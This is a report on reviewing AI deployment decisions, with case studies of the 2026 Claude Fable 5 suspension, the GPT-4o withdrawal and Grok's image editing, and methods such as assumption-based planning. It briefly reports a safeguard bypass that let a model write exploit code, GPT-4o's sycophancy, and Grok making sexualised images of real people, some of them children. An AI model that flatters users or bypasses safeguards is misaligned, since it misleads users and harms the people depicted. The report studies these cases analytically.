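# Reviewing high-stakes AI deployment decisions before they are taken

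## What does a decision review examine that a model test does not?

A decision review examines, before anyone commits to an action, whether it is likely to achieve its aim, given how others may react and what the alternatives are. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need such a review when they decide whether to release a model, widen access to it or withdraw it. Governments need one when they decide whether to hand a public function to an AI system or restrict a model already on the market. These decisions are hard to undo because people keep the models they have downloaded, customers build products on a service, and a rival that has brought its launch forward in response is unlikely to postpone it again.

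Model tests measure what a model can do and how well its protections hold. Reviewers need those results, but the decision to release a model can fail even if the model behaves in use exactly as it did in testing. Competitors, governments or users may react in ways nobody considered, or there may have been a better option that nobody proposed.

### Some terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category as others overtake it.

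A safeguard is a measure against harm from an AI system, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as the use of prompts designed to get past safeguards and make a system produce harmful content. Some jailbreaks work only in particular circumstances, while a universal jailbreak gives access to a wide range of what the safeguards block.

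According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic was defending the model against its own government at the time, so this report deserves some caution. The company also conceded that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. This concession is easier to believe because it did not help Anthropic's case. If it is right, anyone who releases a frontier model has to judge how much safeguard failure to accept.

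A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it did about the risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, all of which the company treats as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it. Because the underlying model is the same, Anthropic could not have decided who should get which version from its capability scores alone.

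### Three questions

Reviewers of a decision try to answer three questions:

1. Will the action do what the people proposing it intend?
2. How will others respond?
3. What else could be done?

To judge whether an action will do what its developers intend, reviewers need a stated aim, and stating one has proved difficult for general-purpose models. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that developers determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether deployment should proceed. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared the preparations for OpenAI's GPT-4 model with that framework and found this recommendation hard to apply, because it is unclear what the intended purpose of a language model is when people will use it in a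 huge number of fields.

Purpose is easier to assess when reviewers examine the decision instead of the model, because a release has a purpose even when the model has no particular one. The developer may want to earn revenue, gather evidence from real use, help defenders, or keep up with a rival. Reviewers can ask whether releasing the model in this form and on this date would achieve that aim.

The question about responses concerns third parties, meaning anyone outside the deciding organisation whose response affects the outcome, such as rivals, governments, users, attackers or the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the social impact of a given level of capability depends partly on where people deploy a system, how they use it and how different actors respond. Even some quantities that seem technical depend on other people. One is marginal risk, the extent to which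 a release raises risk above the level that existing models and other technologies already pose. If a rival publishes a comparable model the week before a planned launch, the marginal risk of the launch falls even though the waiting model's test scores stay the same.

To compare the alternatives, reviewers need a baseline. This is the no-action alternative, the expected course of events if the proposed action is not taken. Conditions seldom stay the same in that case, because rivals and attackers continue to act. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose that critics ask at the very start of a project whether the problem needs AI at all, and work through scenarios in which the system succeeds technically but fails commercially, ethically or socially. They argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models and has lost touch with its origins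 in strategic red teaming, in which people attack the assumptions of a plan. They base their argument on the history of the practice and have not tested it in a trial, but their scenarios raise questions that no model test could answer.

The three questions overlap because the success of most plans depends on what other people do. It is still useful to separate them, because engineers can say a good deal about whether a safeguard will hold but little about what a rival's board or a ministry will do next month.

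### Testing, audit and impact assessment

Organisations already carry out several kinds of check on AI systems, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Activity | Object examined | Question asked | Who uses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | A model and its safeguards | What can the model do, and do the safeguards hold? | The developer's technical and safety staff, government testers, readers of the system card |
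| Audit | An organisation's claims, systems and practices | Are the claims true, and do the practices meet the standard? | Boards, regulators, investors, insurers, customers |
| Impact assessment | The effects of a system on people and institutions | Who stands to gain or suffer, and how much? | Public bodies, regulators, people affected |
| Decision review | A proposed action, its aim and its alternatives | Is the action likely to achieve its aim, given how others may react, and is there a better one? | The person or body about to decide |

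GPT-4 illustrates the limits of model testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for ways the model could fail or cause harm, then used feedback from human raters to train out many of the faults. One group of testers, the Alignment Research Center, called its own work insufficient. Even with better tests, someone would still have had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and the Federation observed that developers could mostly decide that for themselves. A more exact list of faults helps whoever makes the decision, but they also need to know what the release is worth and what happens if they wait.

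The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evaluation gap, in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Better measurement might narrow that gap, but it would not show how a developer's competitors will react to the decision.

Auditors come closer to reviewing the decision because they examine the organisation as well as its products. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which is confirming that a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which is any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation operating it. The audits they propose combine the two and also cover how a company makes safety decisions. Such an auditor could confirm that a company held the meetings and gathered the evidence that its release policy requires. To conclude that the release itself was a mistake, the auditor would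 also need a standard for good decisions.

Impact assessment is the practice closest to decision review, since both consider the world outside the model. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists downstream impact assessment separately from the evaluation of systems. The main difference from decision review is that an impact assessor starts with the system and traces its effects, including effects on people the deciding organisation never considered, while a decision reviewer starts with the aim and asks whether the proposed action is the way to achieve it. Some impact assessments do compare alternatives, and to that extent they are decision reviews.

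Safety cases also overlap with decision reviews. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and a developer or regulator may base a deployment decision on it. But a release can be acceptably safe and still serve no useful purpose, or be worse than a release to different people a month later.

### The decisions that call for review

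The most familiar deployment decision is whether to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. With that finding, OpenAI still had to decide whether to release the model, with which protections and to whom.

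Widening access is a separate decision from first release, even when the model stays the same. A developer that extends access from a few trusted partners to the general public changes who can attack the safeguards, who depends on the service and who feels obliged to respond.

Withdrawing a system can cause harm, but people may leave the decision unexamined because it looks cautious. Majumdar and colleagues point out that safety-critical routines often depend on a system in ways that aren't obvious, and can fail once it is gone. Users moving to a replacement may also face gaps in service or misunderstand which system they are dealing with.

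When a government uses AI in its own work, the third parties include its own citizens. If a benefits agency has a model read claims first, claimants will learn what wording gets through, caseworkers may stop reading closely, and courts may want reasons that nobody recorded. A test of how accurately the model reads a claim form may not reveal any of these problems.

Finally, a government may intervene in a deployment it does not run, so the result depends on how the company chooses, or is able, to comply. In June 2026, for example, a US export control directive on access by foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

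### Why purposive action goes astray

The problem is much older than AI. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why purposeful actions so often have consequences that people did not foresee. Sociologists almost unanimously credit the article with starting their debate on the subject, as Mica (2015) notes in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. Merton named five sources of unforeseen consequences, which need not be bad.

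Ignorance is the most obvious obstacle to foreseeing a decision's effects. People act on partial knowledge, some situations are too complex to predict, and learning more takes time they need for other things. For example, the Federation of American Scientists notes in passing that the makers of a model like GPT-4 generally do not expect to know the full range of its uses when they release it.

In Merton's account, error often comes from habit, when people repeat an action that worked before without checking that the circumstances are still the same. Something similar can happen when an organisation replaces one AI system with another. Majumdar and colleagues warn that staff may carry over outdated assumptions about what the system can do, and that this may lead to accidents with the new one.

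Someone who wants an immediate result badly enough stops considering the later ones, even if the information about them is readily available. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

Basic values can have the same effect for more respectable reasons. Someone who acts on principle may consider the consequences irrelevant. Merton's example was religious asceticism. Believers worked hard and spent little, so they accumulated wealth, which weakened their asceticism. An AI developer devoted to openness might publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, for anyone to download. It does not ask who will use them, because no answer would change its mind. If criminals then use the model in a serious attack, lawmakers may restrict open publication for everybody.

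The last source is the public prediction that defeats itself, because a forecast can change what people do once they hear it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that security staff began preparing for a wave of AI-assisted attacks when Anthropic revealed its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. If their preparations work, the attacks will do less damage than people feared, and the warning will look exaggerated because people heeded it.

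Mica describes the whole classification as a set of cognitive limits on foresight. That description fits ignorance and error well, but it fits interest and values less well because they concern what people want or believe to be right. The difference affects how to organise a review. More research can reduce ignorance, but it will do little for a manager who has promised a launch date. In that case, someone without a stake in the date has to examine the decision. Merton worked from historical examples and gave no frequencies, so we cannot tell from his article which source does the most damage in AI decisions.

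He warned of two difficulties in judging an action afterwards. It is hard to prove that the action, and not something else, caused a consequence, and people tend to revise their account of what they meant to achieve. Reviewers who write down the aim beforehand leave less room for such revision.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer has built a model that finds flaws in software, including flaws the software's makers do not know about. The developer plans to give the model to 50 vetted security firms and release it to the public 60 days later. It wants the firms to find the worst flaws in widely used software, and the makers to fix them, before anyone with bad intentions has the same tool.

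Suppose also that the tests have gone well. The model finds flaws reliably, the version for general release refuses requests to write attacks, and no tester has found a universal jailbreak.

Those results leave much of the plan unexamined. After a firm finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a correction and its customers have to install it, and 60 days may be too short for both. The firms may keep some of what they find for paying clients instead of reporting it. A rival that hears of the plan may launch a similar model at once, without allowing any time for repairs. Attackers may try to gain access through the least careful of the 50 firms. A government may ask for early access or try to stop the general release, and software makers left off the list may object publicly that their competitors got a head start.

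The plan also sets a date and names no condition that would postpone it. Developers have arranged such releases differently. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It hoped to offer all its users the same level of capability later, provided it had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. Anthropic later limited direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations, and offered the public the same model with tighter safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1.

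## How have AI deployments failed through other people's reactions?

One risk in the hypothetical case was that a government would try to stop the general release. The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after a launch. OpenAI and xAI have also reversed deployment decisions within weeks, OpenAI because its customers objected and xAI because regulators and governments did.

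### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. The safeguards were triggered, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs in collaboration with the US government.

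Fable 5 went through extensive checks before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, took part in the safeguard testing. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws. Neither government raised a clear objection before the launch, according to Zhang's *Fable 5被封禁前24小时*, an account on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. But the tests only examined whether the safeguards would hold. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and it later acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one.

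Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found such a bypass within two days. Accounts differ on how it reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call about something else, and that officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a source quoted by Politico, who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. After three calls without agreement, the Commerce Department sent an export control directive shortly after 5 p.m., and Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

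The government was concerned that the bypass gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found it, Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the administration had then acted reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to give to the public without safeguards, so officials had some reason to treat any bypass as serious, particularly while they did not know its extent.

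Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic over Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. Semafor's sources also said the government suspected a China-linked group of using the Fable 5 bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

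Anthropic objected that the finding was minor because the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The directive gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The company warned that if every developer had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would halt across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

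Anthropic has published the more detailed evidence on the technical question. In one case in the Amazon report, Fable 5 wrote code showing how a flaw could be exploited. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eight other models that produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they don't settle whether officials acted unreasonably with the information they had on 12 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a congressional committee that the directive was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026).

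### An order wider than its wording

The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American citizens could legally have kept using them. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

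The legal basis was even narrower. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the rules the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The essay also questions whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export, since they never see the model's weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

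American businesses with no foreign staff could lose service too. Greenberg Traurig warned that Fable 5 might be built into internal tools, autonomous agents or sales platforms, some of which switch automatically to the newest model. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 from the defenders it was meant to help and weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials may not have minded how broadly the shutdown affected the US, because they had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether.

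The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it, and Nolan describes renewed calls in Europe for AI systems under national control. If those calls lead to lasting investment in rival systems, they may matter more to US companies than the weeks of lost service.

The Commerce Department allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day with an additional filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained about these blocked programming requests and about refusals to answer basic biology questions.

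Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. This was in addition to the voluntary framework for pre-release review that a presidential order had set up on 2 June. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they do not follow that framework. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

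### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu for most users. It wanted to spare people a confusing choice by having ChatGPT pick a suitable version of GPT-5 for each request. Developers who paid for direct access to GPT-4o kept it.

OpenAI had tested the replacement thoroughly. The system card for GPT-5 reported that the new model was an improvement, with fewer factual errors and less sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. OpenAI had already had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that April because of sycophancy.

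When OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, many users objected on Reddit and X. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend. The mechanism that chose between versions of GPT-5 also broke down on launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that this had made the new model seem much less capable. It is therefore hard to say how much of the anger was about the withdrawal.

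Within about a day, Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and by 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, though not for free users. He wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. OpenAI had to keep running a model it had planned to retire from ChatGPT, and it lost some of the simplicity that the change was meant to achieve.

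OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Some of them protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. A count of users would have been a poor guide to the reaction in August, because it doesn't measure how strongly they feel.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit pictures posted by other people, without needing the poster's consent. The edits were made by Grok, the AI model from X's sister company xAI. Users could also ask for an edit in a public reply, and Grok would post the result there.

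It is unclear what the companies had checked. X was legally required to assess risks before making significant changes to its service, and investigators in Britain and the European Union later looked into whether it had done so.

Users soon asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often complied. Some of the pictures showed children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The British government said it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent.

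The people in the pictures were harmed most. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and could not tell how many of the people shown had consented, so the total is only a rough guide to the abuse.

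X first let only paying subscribers request images in public replies, which the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. On 14 January X withdrew the use that had caused the outcry, announcing that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It kept the editing feature for other uses. Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so at the start of February.

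Testing the model would have revealed some of this, unlike the trouble over GPT-4o, because a tester could have asked Grok to undress someone in a photo. But a private test would have revealed less about the effect of letting strangers do it in public, beneath the victim's own post.

### Which reactions were foreseeable?

All three reactions may look more predictable now than they were, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this tendency, called hindsight bias, in experiments first published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

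In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Fischhoff gave each of the other four groups an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups were misinformed.

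Students who had not been told an outcome gave the Gurkas a 21.3% chance of beating the British on average. Those told that the Gurkas had won put it at 38.4%, although the British had won. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, and made 24 such comparisons. In all 24, the outcome seemed more likely to people who had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more the report of it tended to raise the estimate.

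Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of students, those told of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those told of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.11. Someone looking back at the Fable 5 affair will similarly pick out Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon and pass over the months the company spent working with security agencies.

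In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to disregard the outcome and answer as they would have without knowing it, but they still overestimated what they would have known. A third experiment showed that people also overestimate what others had known. The participants were students with no stake in the events they judged, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a company's board or an official inquiry. Fischhoff also acknowledged that learning an outcome can sometimes justify changing an estimate, because the outcome is evidence about how such situations work.

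A stricter test of foreseeability is therefore needed. The one proposed here is this reference's own and has two conditions:

1. A specific warning was available to the people deciding before they committed themselves.
2. Heeding it would have changed their choice.

The first condition requires dated evidence of a warning, such as a memo or a published complaint, because memories of what everyone knew are open to the hindsight bias Fischhoff found. The warning has to identify who would react and roughly how. The second condition excludes warnings that the decision-makers would have had good reason to set aside, perhaps because every alternative was worse.

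X could have foreseen the reaction to Grok's editing button and acted to prevent it. In August 2025, four months before the button appeared, a journalist at The Verge found that xAI's video tool made topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity, and the Consumer Federation of America and other groups urged US authorities to investigate. These events showed both the kind of abuse to expect and which officials were likely to respond. X could have launched the button with the restriction it adopted in January 2026. But a better forecast would have changed nothing if the companies had foreseen the outcry and judged the attention worth having.

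The GPT-4o case also passes, though less clearly. OpenAI's system card, published in August 2024, discussed emotional reliance and mentioned a tester who had told the model, "This is our last day together." The card warned of attachment but did not predict a protest, so someone would still have had to connect the warning with the plan to remove the model. OpenAI could have heeded it with little effort by leaving GPT-4o in the menu and announcing a retirement date.

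Whether the reaction to Fable 5 was foreseeable depends on who knew what. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before the launch, according to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay. Knowing this would have been specific enough, but a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no indication that the government saw the export of Fable 5 as a threat. Anthropic had only more general warnings. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and officials had asked it to cut off one Mythos customer. Neither suggested export controls on a public model that the government had helped to test. On the present evidence, the directive fails the first condition. A milder reaction was foreseeable because Anthropic had predicted narrow jailbreaks, and the company could have tried to agree with officials beforehand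 on how to judge their severity. It began drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the shutdown.

The same test applies to the government's directive, which also depended on how others responded. Officials could have learned during the calls with Amodei that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. But they had already asked it to withdraw the whole model, so knowing this would probably not have changed their choice. The prospect of alarming allies might have mattered more to them if someone had raised it. Kessler told Congress that the directive had gone through no interagency review, and that such a letter does not need the State Department's formal approval.

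## How can reviewers find the assumptions a decision depends on?

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, its plan depended on users accepting a replacement that did better in tests. People rarely write such assumptions down, so they have little reason to check them. Several methods help reviewers find them before a decision. The best known comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that developed it for the US Army.

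### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan and looks for the assumptions that could make it fail if they turned out to be wrong. The Army was trying to plan 30 years ahead, and its planners had been extending current trends, which works badly in very uncertain times, such as those after the Soviet empire collapsed.

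An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. This definition leaves out whether the assertion is true, because people often mistake judgments for facts. For example, "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, but somebody estimated the number indirectly.

Reviewers find the assumptions by reading the plan, interviewing its writers and looking for choices that other planners might not have made. If an army favours attack over defence, its planners must believe something about future wars that makes attack the better choice. A promise to train the best possible soldiers reveals little, since any army would make it. In the hypothetical case from the start of this reference, the developer's promise to release its flaw-finding model responsibly reveals almost nothing for the same reason, but the 60-day gap before general release shows that the developer thinks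 60 days are enough for repairs.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most useful. The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind a draft of Army doctrine, 15 of which the draft stated. The team published nine of the 23 as examples and later decided that, of those nine, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

The team considered an assumption important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan. Dewar later called such assumptions load-bearing in his book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing. The Army also expected to fight alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing for it, but this assumption was not load-bearing because its doctrine would still have held if it had fought alone.

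Reviewers then ask which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. The event need not be probable. The Army had long assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. Planners could have imagined the Europeans asking it to leave, or American voters demanding a withdrawal. The assumption actually failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which would not have seemed the most plausible cause beforehand.

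The RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years, so that they would think beyond current events. The experts had to guess the Army's role in the new world, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about it. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and important. The experts then saw everyone's questions and were asked to choose ten again, and 14 of the 16 completed the exercise. Reviewers of a model release could ask colleagues which ten questions they would ask a year after launch to find out whether the release had worked.

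For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planners define signposts, events or thresholds that show the assumption weakening or strengthening. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues give an example from the oil company Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on gas prices staying high, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet supplies. Shell's planners reasoned that a Soviet opening to the West would need reformers to lead it, and identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan among the possible leaders. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The strategist Peter Schwartz told this story after the event, and it does not show how many of Shell's other signposts came to nothing.

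Finally, the planners choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, a driver with an unreliable car has to get to a dinner. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. Hedging actions are harder to think of because the planners have to treat the failure as certain and work out what they would then wish they had done.

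The evidence that the method works comes mainly from the people who developed it. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term test can prove a planning method's worth, and that even following one plan for years would show little without a competing plan to compare it with. They point out that Army planners found the method useful. Dewar later reported that a typical application uncovers at least one or two dangerous hidden assumptions. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. He agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

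### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check, to examine a judgment about the world. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), describe it as a systematic effort to state and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reading of the evidence. It is one of the techniques in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). According to an online summary, *Key Assumptions Check*, analysts ask of each assumption:

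- How confident are we that it is correct, and why?
- What information might undermine it?
- Could it have been true in the past but be less so now?
- If it proved wrong, would our conclusion change significantly?

The last question is close to Dewar's test for a load-bearing assumption. Some versions of the check bring in outsiders and classify each assumption as supported, uncertain or unsupported.

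The summary gives the example of the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when investigators assumed they were looking for a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. That is several assumptions, and any one could be wrong even if the others were right. Reviewers often need to split assumptions about a release in the same way. For example, "the safeguards will hold" combines a claim about universal jailbreaks with one about narrow jailbreaks, and the evidence for the two may differ greatly.

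Analysts who run the check also note developments that should make them reconsider, much like signposts. They do not choose shaping and hedging actions, because they advise on a judgment and somebody else decides what to do about it. A decision review has to include choosing those actions.

### Grading the evidence

Boards often approve AI projects based on a case prepared by the people who want them. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, argues that ordinary risk registers do not correct this, because they list threats to a plan everyone has already accepted. He proposes a form of strategic red teaming in which a team independent of the plan's promoters tests what must be true for the plan to deserve approval. He would reserve this for major AI commitments, since it takes a lot of work.

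The model has six components:

1. In mission-alignment testing, the team asks whether the AI system serves the organisation's mission or has started to drive it.
2. In assumption mapping, it lists the assumptions the plan needs and grades the evidence for each.
3. In dependency stress testing, it works through the failure of one supplier, or several together, and checks whether the organisation could switch or recover.
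4. In economic-fragility testing, it reduces the expected benefits and raises the costs to find where the plan stops paying and which spending is irreversible.
5. In regulatory-exposure simulation, it checks whether the organisation knows its legal duties, has given each one an owner, and can show that it will meet them on time.
6. In accountability-boundary testing, it traces who can explain, override, approve and put right what the system does.

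Janssen wrote the model mainly for organisations that adopt AI, so a developer deciding on a release would have to adapt it. The regulatory component covers existing duties, so Anthropic probably could not have used it to foresee the directive of June 2026, which imposed a new one.

The team gives the evidence for each assumption one of six grades.

| Grade | Evidence | What follows for the board |
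|---|---|---|
| Documented | Current, traceable and relevant evidence supports the assumption | It can defend the assumption unless something contradicts it |
| Tested | An operational test, simulation, pilot, audit or independent review supports it | It has a stronger basis for approval |
| Inferred | Similar cases or expert judgment support it, without a direct test | It should record the uncertainty explicitly |
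| Asserted | Someone has stated it without enough evidence | It should not rely on the assumption |
| Contradicted | Evidence goes against it or shows a serious inconsistency | It should redesign the plan, reject it or explicitly accept the risk |
| Unknown | Evidence is unavailable, or someone has withheld it | It should treat the gap itself as a finding |

The grades describe how good the evidence is, and Janssen warns against reading them as probabilities. They also don't measure how soon an assumption might fail. For example, good documents may show that no rival has a comparable model today but give little evidence of whether one will next month. Reviewers therefore need Dewar's question about vulnerability as well as the grade.

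Each assumption also goes into a register with the evidence for and against it, the person answerable for that evidence, and a falsification condition, which is an observation that would show the assumption is false. To write this condition, planners have to make the assumption specific. Almost no event could disprove "the release will help defenders", but a count of the worst flaws still unrepaired on day 60 could disprove "software makers will have fixed the worst flaws by day 60".

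Janssen says his model "has not yet been empirically tested across organizations". He suggests applying it to past AI projects that failed, running exercises in which boards decide with and without its findings, measuring whether independent reviewers give the same grades, and trying it on a live decision. Hindsight bias could affect the study of past failures. Reviewers may also grade the same assumption differently, with one calling it "inferred" and another "asserted". Janssen's own account of the grades is not quite consistent, as his outline of assumption mapping lists four and omits "tested" and "unknown".

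### When to start looking

By the time a board reviews a release, the developer may have spent a year building the model and promised it to customers. Majumdar and colleagues want critics involved from the moment someone conceives of the system. These critics would ask who is driving the project and why, what new problems it might create, and how adversaries might exploit the system. The people involved should also agree on what a good outcome looks like and what the system must not do.

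Dewar and colleagues give the opposite advice for their own method, which they find more useful on a mature plan because a tentative one is less likely to reveal the critical trade-offs. Planning also creates assumptions that did not exist at the start. In the hypothetical case, critics could have asked at the outset whether software makers could cope with a flood of newly discovered flaws. They could not have questioned the 60 days, because nobody had chosen that number yet. A developer therefore has reason to invite challenges both early, when more of the project can still change, and later, when there is more of the plan to examine.

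### A register for the hypothetical release

The register below is an example written for this report, based on the plan to give 50 vetted firms a 60-day head start. In this example, the developer has tested the model's safeguards and checked the firms' records but has not yet spoken to any software makers.

| Assumption | Grade and reason | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider gains access through the 50 firms | Inferred: the firms have good records, but nobody has tested their access controls | A firm cannot explain the volume or origin of requests from its account | Prepare to cut off one firm without interrupting the others |
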